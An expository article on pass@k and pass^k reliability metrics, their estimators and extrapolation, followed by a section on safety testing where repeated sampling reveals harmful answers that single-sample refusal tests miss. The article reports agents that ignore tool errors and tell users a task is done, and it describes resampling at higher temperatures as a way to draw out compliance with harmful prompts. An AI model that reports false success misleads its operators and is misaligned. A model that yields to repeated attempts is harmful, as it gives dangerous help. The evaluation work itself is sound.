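Pass@k requires at least one correct sample, while pass^k, read "pass hat k", is the probability that all k are correct. For a set of questions, each measure is the average over the questions. The two part quickly, as the values for eight samples show:

| Success probability p | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.00000001 |
| 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.004 |
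| 0.9 | 1.000 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 1.000 | 0.92 |

At p = 0.9, at least one of eight samples is almost certain to be right, but all eight are right less than half the time. Raising pass^8 to 0.99 would require a p of about 0.999.

### Which measure fits which task

*τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k because pass@k didn't suit such work. Programmers can run unit tests on k candidate programs and keep one that passes, so pass@k measures their chance of success. A customer-service agent gets one attempt at changing a customer's flight, and it should handle the same request correctly for every customer. Retrying also doesn't undo a refund sent to the wrong person.

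Pass@k can make almost anything look good if k is large enough. Brooker (2026) gives the example of a 20-sided die with one winning face, which wins 5 percent of the time but has a pass@25 of 72 percent and a pass@100 of 99.4 percent. He accepts the measure where tasks are simple, the evaluator is reliable and no person has to sit through the failures. The second condition is demanding, because an evaluator that accepts some wrong answers can let many through even when pass@k is high.

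### Estimating both measures from a few samples

Nobody knows p exactly, so testers draw n samples for a question, count the c correct ones and use these counts to estimate pass@k and pass^k. The obvious method is to replace p with c/n. With three correct samples out of ten, this gives a pass@5 of 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832 and a pass^2 of 0.3² = 0.09. Both estimates are biased, meaning that their average over many repetitions differs from the true value.

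The unbiased method looks at every possible set of k samples among the n and counts the share of sets that succeed. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, the estimators are

pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Of the 252 ways to choose five samples from ten, 21 use only the seven wrong samples, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917. Of the 45 possible pairs, three contain only correct samples, so the estimate of pass^2 is 3/45 = 0.067.

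An example with two samples and p = 0.5 shows why counting sets works. The chances of zero, one and two correct samples are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the true pass@2 is 0.75. Putting c/n in the formula gives estimates of 0, 0.75 and 1, which average 0.625. Counting sets gives 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.75. For pass^2, the true value is 0.25. Putting c/n in the formula gives an average of 0.375, while counting sets gives 0.25. In general, putting c/n in the formulas makes estimates of pass@k too low on average and estimates of pass^k too high. Averaging over more questions reduces random error but doesn't remove this bias.

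An unbiased estimate can still be far off for a single question. If none of ten samples is correct, the estimate of pass@k is zero for every k, yet this happens 60 percent of the time for a question with p = 0.05. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that the estimated standard error is also zero in this case, so the result looks certain when it isn't. The same false certainty arises when all ten samples are correct.

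Both estimators need at least k samples per question. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which ran each of 500 tasks ten times, criticizes many papers for reporting only the average score, often from a single run. Readers cannot calculate pass@k or pass^k from that average for any k above one.

### The same average with different reliability

Two models can both score 50 percent on average and still differ widely. With p = 0.5 on every question, pass@10 is 0.999 and pass^10 is 0.001. With p = 1 on half of the questions and p = 0 on the rest, both measures are 0.5 for any k. For k = 2, the effect has a simple formula. If m is the average of p over the questions and v is its variance, then

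pass@2 = 1 − (1 − m)² − v

pass^2 = m² + v

The more the questions differ in difficulty, the less a second attempt helps and the more consistent the model is on any given question.

Recent agents differ in this way. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 office tasks in retail, hotel booking, car insurance, banking support and consulting, such as updating an insurance claim under a company's rules. Each model attempted each task 20 times, starting each time with a fresh copy of the company's databases. An attempt counted as correct only if it left the records exactly as required. The table gives percentages for six of the models. The last column gives the share of tasks that the model completed correctly in all 20 attempts, which is the unbiased estimate of pass^20.

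| Model | Average score | pass@20 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 79.1 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 | 91.1 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9 | 86.8 | 16.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 71.0 | 45.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4 | 93.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7 | 89.3 | 7.5 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ by one point on average, but Astra is more consistent. It always completed 231 tasks, never completed 147 and was inconsistent on the remaining 129, while Kimi was inconsistent on 408. Kimi would be the better choice with a reliable checker and cheap retries; otherwise, Astra would be.

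Li and colleagues report a pass^20 of 17.6 percent for Kimi, above the 13.4 percent in the table, because they mostly raise the observed success rate, c/n, to the 20th power. A task completed 19 times out of 20 then counts as 0.95²⁰, or 0.36 of a success, while the unbiased estimator counts it as zero. They chose the biased estimator because the unbiased one cannot distinguish between models on hard tasks that none of them completes all 20 times.

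Some of the inconsistency comes from outside the agent. Another language model played the user at a temperature of 0.3, so the wording of the conversation varied between attempts, and timeouts and other technical errors counted as failures. These are reasonable to include for someone who will run the agent with real users and servers. On average, about 80 percent of failures involved an agent that didn't recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup, and some agents carried on as if the action had worked. Such an agent may tell the user that everything is done, so the operator has no sign that a retry is needed.

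Pass^20 measures success over 20 attempts at the same task, so it overstates how often an agent would complete 20 different tasks. If the tasks are drawn independently at random from the benchmark, the chance of completing them all is the average score to the power of 20. For GPT-6 Astra, that is 0.583²⁰, or about one in 50,000, compared with a pass^20 of 45.6 percent. Its success depends mainly on which task it gets, and a set of 20 will nearly always include one it cannot do. An owner who can identify those tasks in advance and avoid assigning them to the agent would get much better results.

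Other benchmarks also show gaps between occasional and consistent success:

- *SWE Atlas* (2026) tests coding agents on work other than fixing reported bugs. Scores were two to three times lower on pass^3 than on pass@3, and many models failed roughly half of the tasks on all three attempts. If every task were equally hard, a pass@3 of 50 percent would imply a pass^3 below 1 percent, so a drop of only two or three times means that the tasks differ widely in difficulty.
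- CAR-bench lists a pass^3 of 0.58 for Claude Opus 4.6, against an average score of 0.67. GPT-5.2 has a slightly higher average, 0.68, but a lower pass^3, 0.53.
- *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents multi-stage analytical tasks, divided into three tiers called go, divert and stop. On the divert tier, pass^3 was zero for 11 of 13 agents and at most 0.11 for the others. GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3 on the stop tier, so it either succeeded on all three attempts at a task or failed on all three. GLM-5.3-Flash was steadier on the go tier than on the stop tier, and Claude Sonnet 5 was the reverse.

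A better average score therefore doesn't guarantee more consistent behaviour. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found low consistency in every model it tested, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. It suggests that larger models can approach a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. Li and colleagues' results don't fit that explanation well, because Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra were far more consistent than the much smaller Qwen model.

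### How success grows with more attempts

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) made the best-known measurements of pass@k at large k in *Large Language Monkeys*. They drew 10,000 samples per problem from models now well out of date, on mathematics, competitive programming and formal proofs. Success kept rising as the number of samples grew. Gemma-2B, a very small Google model, solved 0.02 percent of the programming problems with one sample and 7.1 percent with 10,000. Pythia-160M, which is even smaller, went from 0.27 to 57 percent on MATH, the collection from which MATH500 comes. But no Pythia model solved any of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts at each, so sampling cannot make up for an ability the model lacks entirely.

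Repeated attempts could also save money. Five attempts per issue with a cheap DeepSeek model solved 29.6 percent of 300 real software issues for a total of $10.80, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24.0 percent for $39. An issue counted as solved if any attempt passed the project's tests, and about 11 percent of the issues had tests that could give different results for the same program.

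Without an automatic way to check answers, the selection methods tested missed most of the gain from drawing more samples. Llama-3-8B's pass@k on MATH rose from 82.9 percent at 100 samples to 98.4 percent at 10,000. Over the same range, the best of three selection methods, using voting and a reward model, improved only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

A correct final answer can also come from a lucky guess, so Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought that ended in the right answer to grade-school problems. They found over 90 percent of them valid. Only 15 of the 105 came from problems that the model solved at most a tenth of the time, and 11 of those 15 were valid. Three of the four invalid ones came from a problem with an error in its answer key. That problem was also the only one where Llama-3-70B never matched the answer key in 10,000 attempts.

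Brown and colleagues fitted most of their results with the curve

pass@k ≈ exp(a × k^b)

where a and b are negative numbers that depend on the model and the benchmark. For Llama-3-8B on MATH, a curve through the values at 100 and 10,000 samples has a = −2.24 and b = −0.54. It gives 94.7 percent at 1,000 samples and 60.5 percent at 16. Calculations by Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, from the same released samples put the measured values at 93.3 and 66.9 percent. The curve is a fair summary, then, but it can be several points off outside the range used to draw it. On formal proofs, Llama-3-8B's results didn't follow such a curve closely at all.

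### Why the last questions take so long

For any one question, the chance that all k samples fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. With p = 0.01, it falls from 37 percent at 100 samples to 0.004 percent at 1,000. The fitted curve falls much more slowly, and each tenfold increase in samples still leaves about 29 percent of the previous failures.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the difference by a small fraction of questions with extremely low success probabilities. These few questions stay unsolved for so long that they slow the average, even though the chance of failure on each one shrinks exponentially. To make the effect easy to see, suppose a benchmark has four equally large groups of questions, with p = 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The percentage of each group that the model solves at least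 once is:

| Samples | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 19 |
| 100 | 100 | 63 | 10 | 1 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 63 | 10 | 68 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 63 | 91 |

Each group goes from mostly unsolved to solved within about two rows, but the total rises steadily because a harder group always remains. After k samples, the unsolved questions are mainly those with p below about 1/k.

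Schaeffer and colleagues turned this into a theorem. If the density of questions near p = 0 has the form C × p^(b − 1), where C is a constant, then the share of questions with no correct sample is close to C × Γ(b) × k^−b for large k, which is a power law. Here Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. For instance, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, both C and b are 1, and the formula gives 1/k, close to the exact answer of 1/(k + 1). Under mild conditions the reverse also holds, so a power law in the failures implies a density of that form near p = 0.

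They tested the explanation on Brown and colleagues' samples from Pythia models and on repeated attempts to make models comply with 159 harmful prompts. For each individual problem or prompt, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as expected. The distributions of p had the predicted tail except for Llama 3 8B, which had no group of extremely resistant prompts. It eventually complied with every harmful prompt, and its curve rose faster than any power law.

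Looking at individual questions was important because more than one explanation fits the average curve. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, fitted Brown and colleagues' curves with a distribution of difficulty much like the one above, and found exponents of around 0.35. At that rate, halving the failures takes about seven times as many samples. But a second model also fitted the curves at large k. It assumes that all questions are equally hard and that later attempts add less and less because they resemble earlier ones. Schaeffer and colleagues' question-by-question results favour the first explanation.

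Training can change the exponent. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, solved a simplified mathematical model in which more training data makes failures fall faster with k, up to a limit set by the randomness of the task. In this model, a developer should spend on training until the limit is near and on repeated attempts after that. The model is linear and assumes a perfect verifier, so for language models this is only a hypothesis.

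The failure rate on a fixed benchmark cannot follow a power law forever. Llama-3-8B never solved two of the 128 MATH problems, even with 10,000 samples for each. If its true chance of solving them is zero, the failure rate will level off at 1.6 percent as more samples are drawn. If the chance is one in a million, the failure rate will eventually approach zero. The existing samples are too few to tell which will happen.

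### What n samples per question leave open

Testers can rarely afford 10,000 samples per question, so they often draw a few dozen and extend the curve. Singh and Singh proved that this step needs information the samples don't contain. Suppose a tester draws n samples for each question and records how many questions had zero correct samples, how many had one, and so on up to n. The argument has four steps:

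1. For a question with success probability p, the chance of c correct samples is C(n, c) × p^c × (1 − p)^(n − c). Multiplied out, this contains no power of p higher than pⁿ.
2. The expected share of questions with each count therefore depends only on n numbers, the averages of p, p², p³ and so on up to pⁿ over all questions.
3. Pass@k, multiplied out in the same way, depends on the averages of the powers up to p^k. If k is at most n, the counts fix all of them.
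4. If k is larger than n, pass@k also depends on averages of higher powers, and different sets of questions can have the same averages up to pⁿ but different ones beyond it.

Adding questions makes the estimates of the first n averages more precise but does not make it possible to estimate the later ones. A benchmark with three samples per question gives estimates of only the first three averages, whether it has a hundred questions or a million.

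The following three sets of questions would look identical to anyone who draws three samples per question:

- Set A has p = 0.2 on half of its questions and p = 0.8 on the other half.
- Set B has p = 0 on 18 percent, p = 0.5 on 64 percent and p = 1 on 18 percent.
- Set C has p spread smoothly between 0 and 1, following a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to 8/9.

In each set, 26 percent of questions are expected to have no correct sample, 24 percent one, 24 percent two and 26 percent three. The sets differ only at larger k:

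| | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Set B | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Set C | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The same limit applies to pass^k, which is the average of p^k. These sets are symmetric around 0.5, so pass^k is one minus the value in the table, and pass^100 is 0.18 for Set B but almost zero for Set A. For a working agent, the corresponding problem arises on tasks where p is slightly below 1. An agent with p = 0.99 has a 0.82 chance of succeeding on 20 attempts in a row, but only about a one in 23,000 chance of succeeding on 1,000 in a row. Some of the 241 tasks that Claude Opus 5 always completed may well be like this.

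The rule has exceptions. If every question in a very large benchmark had either no correct samples or only correct ones, p would have to be 0 or 1 for each question, and pass@k would be known for every k. Singh and Singh therefore measured how wide the gap is in practice. They used the success rates from Brown and colleagues' 10,000 samples per question to calculate the counts of correct samples a tester would see with only 16 or 64 samples per question and an unlimited supply of such questions. They then calculated the lowest and highest failure rates at k = 1,000 among all distributions of p that would produce exactly those counts. The table gives failure rates as the percentage of questions with no correct sample.

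| Benchmark and model | Measured at k = 16 | Measured at k = 1,000 | Possible at k = 1,000, from 16 samples | Possible at k = 1,000, from 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 33.1 | 6.7 | 0.09 to 16.8 | 6.6 to 6.8 |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 19.3 | 3.1 | 0.003 to 7.6 | 3.1 to 3.2 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.21 to 0.48 | 0.21 |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 84.2 | 71.3 | 50.3 to 77.5 | 71.3 |

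With 16 samples, the highest possible failure rate is between 1.5 and 2,612 times the lowest. The factor of 2,612 is for the larger Llama model on MATH, where pass@1,000 could be anywhere from 92.4 to 99.997 percent. That range may be narrow enough for someone who wants to know how many problems the model can solve, but it is a serious problem if the test is meant to find the remaining failures.

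The trouble comes mostly from questions with p between about 1/1,000 and 1/16. At p = 0.005, 16 samples include a correct one only 8 percent of the time, so the question looks much like one with p = 0. With 1,000 samples, however, at least one is correct 99 percent of the time.

Drawing 64 samples removes nearly all of the ambiguity in these four cases, a better result than the theorem alone would suggest. But with p spread evenly between 0 and 1, the highest possible failure rate from 64 samples is still 22 percent above the lowest. Real benchmarks also have a limited number of questions, so the counts are uncertain. Singh and Singh give a simple interval that holds with 95 percent confidence and uses only the number of questions with no correct sample. For a benchmark of 128 questions like the one in the first row, with 16 samples each, the interval typically runs from practically zero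 to 42 percent. A method that used all the counts would give a narrower interval, but they haven't built one.

### Forecasts that assume a shape

Forecasters fill the gap by assuming how p varies across questions. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) make the best case for doing so in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. The common alternative is to estimate pass@k for small k, plot the logarithms and extend a straight line. Kazdan and colleagues point out that ordinary line-fitting ignores that the estimates at different k come from the same samples and vary in precision, and that a power law may appear only at large k. In their tests, straight lines often predicted success rates above 100 percent.

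They assume instead that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family whose density is proportional to p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1). With α = β = 1 the distribution is even, and a small α puts many questions near zero. The number of correct samples per question then follows a Beta-Binomial distribution. A program finds the α and β that make the observed counts most probable, and the predicted failure rate at any k is

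B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

where B is the Beta function, a standard function that most statistical software includes.

Kazdan and colleagues combine this with adaptive sampling. The program always draws its next sample for the question with the fewest correct samples so far, and breaks ties in favour of the question with the fewest attempts. Suppose there are 1,600 samples for 100 questions, and 80 of the questions need two attempts on average for a first success. An even division gives every question 16 samples. Adaptive sampling uses about 160 on the 80 easy questions and leaves about 72 for each of the other 20, which matter more for predicting pass@k at large k. Distinguishing a question with p = 0.25 from one with p = 0.75 does not help predict pass@1,000, since the model will solve both.

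The researchers tested the method on programming problems, mathematics and harmful prompts, checking its predictions against results from 10,000 samples per question. Using roughly one to 100 samples per question, it predicted pass@k up to k = 1,000 more accurately than either straight-line fits or an earlier Beta method by Schaeffer and colleagues, which tended to underestimate success. Most of the benefit may come from the better fit, because the researchers found it hard to isolate the effect of adaptive sampling on real data. Adaptive sampling did have a large advantage on artificial data with a few very hard questions among many easy ones.

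The added assumption is that a Beta distribution describes questions that the samples cannot distinguish. With three samples per question, Sets A, B and C all give the same fitted distribution, Set C, and so the same forecast of 0.99 for pass@100. That is right for Set C, slightly low for Set A and badly wrong for Set B. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that even with unlimited samples per question, the forecast approaches the value for the best-fitting Beta distribution, which may differ from the true pass@k. They also assume that p is never exactly 0 or 1 and that attempts are independent, which excludes agents that learn from a failed attempt and try something else.

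Singh and Singh checked the Beta assumption on the same four combinations, using 64 samples per question. For this check, the reference failure rates include a small correction for questions with no correct answers in 10,000 samples. The correction mainly affects CodeContests.

| Benchmark and model | Failure rate at k = 1,000 (%) | Beta-Binomial forecast (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 6.6 | 8.7 |
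| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.21 | 0.001 |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 68.1 | 72.3 |

Three of the forecasts are usable, though somewhat pessimistic. The GSM8K forecast is too low by a factor of about 200. On that benchmark, 126 of the 127 questions have a success probability above 0.2, and the remaining one was solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts. That question accounts for almost all the failures at k = 1,000, but a smooth curve fitted to the other 126 gives almost no probability to a success rate that low.

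This comparison gave every question the same number of samples, so it doesn't test adaptive sampling. An adaptive program would have found the exceptional question quickly and kept sampling it until the first success, which takes about 770 attempts on average. That would have given direct evidence of how hard the question is, although the Beta distribution might still have fitted that question poorly. As Singh and Singh note, sampling hard questions more often isn't enough by itself to determine pass@k when k is far larger than the number of samples drawn.

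Kazdan and colleagues accurately predicted data held back from the fit, which is evidence that the Beta assumption often works for mathematics and programming problems at k up to about 1,000. Developers with hundreds of millions of users need predictions for k several orders of magnitude larger, especially for rare unsafe behaviour. Those predictions depend on an even smaller group of questions that nobody has observed. Singh and Singh recommend that evaluators estimate pass@k directly up to k = n. For larger k, evaluators should publish the range compatible with the counts next to the forecast, and state which distribution they assumed.

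## Harmful answers that appear in only some samples

Safety testers often give a model a list of harmful requests, draw one answer to each and count the refusals. Each refusal is only one random sample or the output of greedy decoding, so other samples for the same prompt may still be harmful.

The elicitation probability of a prompt, written q, is the chance that one sample shows a specified unwanted behaviour. The chance of seeing that behaviour at least once in k independent samples has the same form as pass@k:

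P(at least once) = 1 − (1 − q)^k

If a prompt produces a harmful answer in 2 percent of samples (q = 2 percent), the chance of getting at least one harmful answer is 18 percent in ten samples and 64 percent in fifty. A test with one sample would miss the behaviour 98 percent of the time, yet if fifty people sent the prompt, at least one of them would probably get a harmful answer.

Temperature can change q greatly, because a refusal often depends on the first few tokens. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, found that 87 of 91 greedy refusals by the small model Qwen2.5-7B on one benchmark began with the same few words. Suppose the first token alone determines whether the model refuses, and at T = 1 the model starts a refusal with probability 0.98 and a harmful answer with probability 0.02. The temperature formula then gives a q of 0.04 percent at T = 0.5 and 12.5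 percent at T = 2, while under greedy decoding the model always refuses.

### Refusals that change from sample to sample

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) put 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. The table gives the percentage of requests whose five answers at a given temperature did not all get the same label.

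| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 | 7.8 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 | 13.9 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 | 16.8 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 | 19.4 |

The flips at temperature zero come partly from hardware and serving software, and partly from the judge. Many are mild, such as a change from a refusal to a partial answer. Across all 20 answers, 24.9 percent of requests had mixed labels. That fell to 11.4 percent when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, and to 17.8 percent when Larsen counted them as compliance.

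Larsen also estimated how often one test per prompt gives the wrong result. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single answer differed from the majority label of all 20 answers about 7.5 percent of the time. The error relative to the majority at the same temperature was 1.3 percent with greedy decoding and 9.7 percent at T = 1. The low greedy figure shows that greedy answers are consistent with one another, but it does not show that the model would also refuse under sampling.

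"Wrong" here means untypical, which is a poor standard when searching for rare harm. If a model complies with a request 20 percent of the time, a single sample has a 20 percent chance of showing it. The majority label of three samples has only a 10 percent chance, and the majority label of 25 almost never shows it. Larsen's recommendation of at least three samples per prompt is useful for finding a model's usual behaviour, but a tester who wants to know whether harmful answers occur at all should record every harmful answer instead of taking a vote.

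Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, tested the same prompts with few samples and with many. Four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, answered about 225 prompts from many risk categories. With three samples per prompt at temperature zero, 81.7 percent of prompt-model pairs showed no failure. Broadwater then drew 100 samples per prompt at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Models often failed intermittently on prompts they had passed with three samples, and models with similar benchmark scores had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two.

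Shallow tests underestimate the share of prompts that can fail, but one sample per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate per answer. Broadwater's claim that shallow tests systematically underestimate the risk of failure is therefore true of the share but not of the average. As with success rates, the average doesn't show whether every prompt fails occasionally or a few fail every time.

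### The worst of many samples

The worst-of-k rate is the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer among k samples. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) reported an early measurement in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*. They trained versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B to recognise when they had begun an unsafe answer and produce a special marker. The software then discards the text so far, and the model starts again. The researchers gave 1,033 harmful prompts to these models and to baselines trained on the same data without backtracking, and a safety classifier judged the answers.

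The table gives the percentage of prompts with an unsafe answer. For comparison, the last column gives the worst-of-ten rate calculated as if every prompt had the same q.

| Model | Greedy | One sample at T = 1 | Worst of ten | Worst of ten with equal q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, baseline | 10.8 | 25.2 | over 80 | 95 |
| Gemma, backtracking | 6.1 | 7.6 | 39 | 55 |
| Llama, baseline | 5.2 | 14.4 | 66 | 79 |
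| Llama, backtracking | 1.5 | 2.8 | 16 | 25 |

The measured rates are lower than those in the last column because q differs between prompts. The researchers started from base models and used fewer than 1,400 pairs of safety examples, so the baselines are weak evidence about commercial models.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five models that their developers had trained for safety. They drew 10,000 samples at T = 1 for each of 313 plainly worded harmful requests, and an automated judge scored every answer. The table gives the percentage of requests with at least one harmful answer.

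| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at smaller sample counts, but to more requests once there were over 1,000 samples per request.

Such reversals happen when two models' failures are distributed differently across prompts. Suppose model A has q = 1 percent on a tenth of the prompts and zero on the rest, while model B has q = 0.02 percent on every prompt. A's average rate is five times as high as B's. With 100 samples per prompt, A gives at least one harmful answer on 6 percent of prompts and B on 2 percent. With 10,000 samples, the figures are 10 percent for A and 86 percent for B. A still produces more harmful answers in total, so the worst-of-k rate alone isn't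 enough to tell which model is safer to use.

If the number of observed failures levels off early as more samples are drawn, that is weak evidence that few failures remain. The chance of seeing at least one harmful answer in k samples is 1 − (1 − q)^k, where q is the chance per sample, and it always rises fastest at the start, whatever q is. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) reports that much of the increase in observed failures comes between small and moderate numbers of samples, and concludes that a moderate number is often enough to reveal most practically observable harm. However, Angell and colleagues found some requests for which a harmful answer appeared only after 10,000 or more samples.

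### Studies that find little difference

Other results make sampling look almost irrelevant to safety. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, measured how often models fulfil 440 potentially unsafe instructions, ten in each of 44 categories. They tested six models both at a temperature of 0.7 and with greedy decoding:

| Model | Fulfilled at T = 0.7 (%) | Fulfilled with greedy decoding (%) |
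|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 22 | 23 |
| Llama-3-70B | 35 | 36 |
| Gemma-7B | 18 | 21 |
| Vicuna-7B | 32 | 37 |
| Mistral-7B | 67 | 65 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 68 | 65 |

The differences were small, and greedy decoding was the less safe setting for four of the six. Xie and colleagues also repeated the sampled test three times on 26 models and found little variation in the overall rates.

However, the overall rate can be stable even when individual answers vary a lot between runs. If a model decided by coin toss whether to fulfil each of the 440 instructions, it would fulfil 50 percent on average, with a standard deviation of only 2.4 percentage points between runs, because the random outcomes largely cancel out.

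Howard and colleagues report that sampling has a small effect even at a temperature of 2. They gave 2,650 prompts to seven models with up to 27 billion parameters and drew ten samples per prompt at each of three temperatures. Where the greedy answer was harmless and not a refusal, only 0.72 to 1.40 percent of the samples at T = 2 were harmful, depending on the model. About half of the prompts in the full set were requests that a model ought to answer. The comparison also leaves out every prompt that the model refused under greedy decoding, so it does not show whether refusals hold under sampling. Even these low rates could add up over repeated samples. If q were the same for every prompt in the comparison, 7 to 13 percent of the prompts would produce a harmful answer within ten samples.

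### How both results can be right

An average can stay flat while the worst-of-k rate rises, because sampling changes behaviour in both directions. It makes a model comply with some requests that it refuses under greedy decoding, and refuse others with which it would comply. Consider 100 harmful requests of three kinds:

| Number of requests | Greedy answer | q under sampling | Requests with harm in ten samples |
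|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Harmful | 0.8 | 10 |
| 20 | Refusal | 0.1 | 13 |
| 70 | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

Greedy decoding gives ten harmful answers. Sampling once per request also gives ten on average, eight from the first row and two from the second. But with ten samples per request, 23 requests produce at least one harmful answer.

In Larsen's data, labels changed most often at a temperature of 1, yet that temperature also had the lowest average compliance rate, 3.0 percent. Larsen suspects that some high-temperature answers were too incoherent to count as compliance.

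Howard and colleagues sampled answers to prompts that the models refused under greedy decoding. At T = 2, an average of 91.9 percent of samples were still coherent refusals, but 14.5 to 38.2 percent of the prompts, depending on the model, produced at least one coherent answer other than a refusal in ten samples. At T = 1, a more usual setting, the range was 3.2 to 17.2 percent. These ranges are upper limits on the share of prompts that produced harmful answers, because an answer that isn't a refusal may still give no harmful help.

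Sampling sometimes raises the average rate of harmful answers. In the backtracking experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the baseline Llama model's rate rose from 5.2 percent with greedy decoding to 14.4 percent with one sample. When a model refuses nearly everything under greedy decoding, there are few harmful answers that sampling could turn into refusals. The higher temperature and the light safety training may also explain part of the difference from the SORRY-Bench results.

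The flip rate also depends on how borderline the prompts are. If a model has only two possible responses and gives one of them with probability q, the chance that five samples don't all agree is 1 − q⁵ − (1 − q)⁵. This is 94 percent at q = 0.5, but only 10 percent at q = 0.02. A flip rate of 19.4 percent could therefore mean that a fifth of the requests are close to q = 0.5 and the rest never change, or that every request has a q of about 4 percent.

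Larsen's data fit the first explanation better. At least one of the 20 answers complied in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model. Among these 454, the median expected number of attempts to get compliance was two, so q was about one half. But 20 samples would miss most prompts with a very small q, so these data can't rule out a large number of such prompts.

The borderline cases were concentrated in requests about copyrighted material. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. By this measure, 89 percent of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with about a fifth of those about hacking or misinformation and none of the 15 about self-harm. These shares imply slightly more unstable requests than Larsen reports in total, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact figures. The ranking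 suggests that a benchmark with many copyright requests will show much more instability than one about self-harm, even with the same model and temperature.

### How much of the variation comes from the judge

Language models do nearly all of the labelling in these studies, and they make mistakes. Larsen tested the judge on requests to which a model gave five identical answers at temperature 0. Because the answers were identical, any difference in their labels must come from the judge, which ran at temperature 1. The labels differed for one of 643 such requests to Llama 3.1 8B and for nine of 154 to Qwen 2.5.

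Those nine account for at least a ninth of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature zero. If the judge had been equally inconsistent on the requests where Qwen's answers varied, it would have caused about 51 of the 81. The same calculation for Llama gives one or two of about 45 flips. Judge error may therefore explain much of Qwen's variation at temperature zero and almost none of Llama's.

Larsen also compared two judges on the answers from these two models. They agreed on 89.1 percent of the labels, with a kappa of 0.62, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Counting only answers on which both judges agreed reduced the flip rate over all 20 answers from 26.8 to 17.5 percent. Larsen points out that this drop doesn't measure judge error exactly, because the filter also removes answers that are truly borderline and keeps any mistakes that both judges make.

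Judge errors matter most in worst-of-k tests, because a single false alarm is enough to mark a prompt as unsafe. Xie and colleagues' judge, a small model trained on human labels, correctly recognised 91.1 percent of refusals. If its errors were independent, it would wrongly mark at least one of ten refusals as harmful 61 percent of the time. The real figure should be lower, because errors probably cluster on particular prompts and styles of answer. For example, Xie and colleagues found that the judge could mistake a harmless bulleted list for compliance, or a harmful answer with a disclaimer for a refusal. The judge is therefore a poor choice for a worst-of-ten test, though it is good enough to compare average rates.

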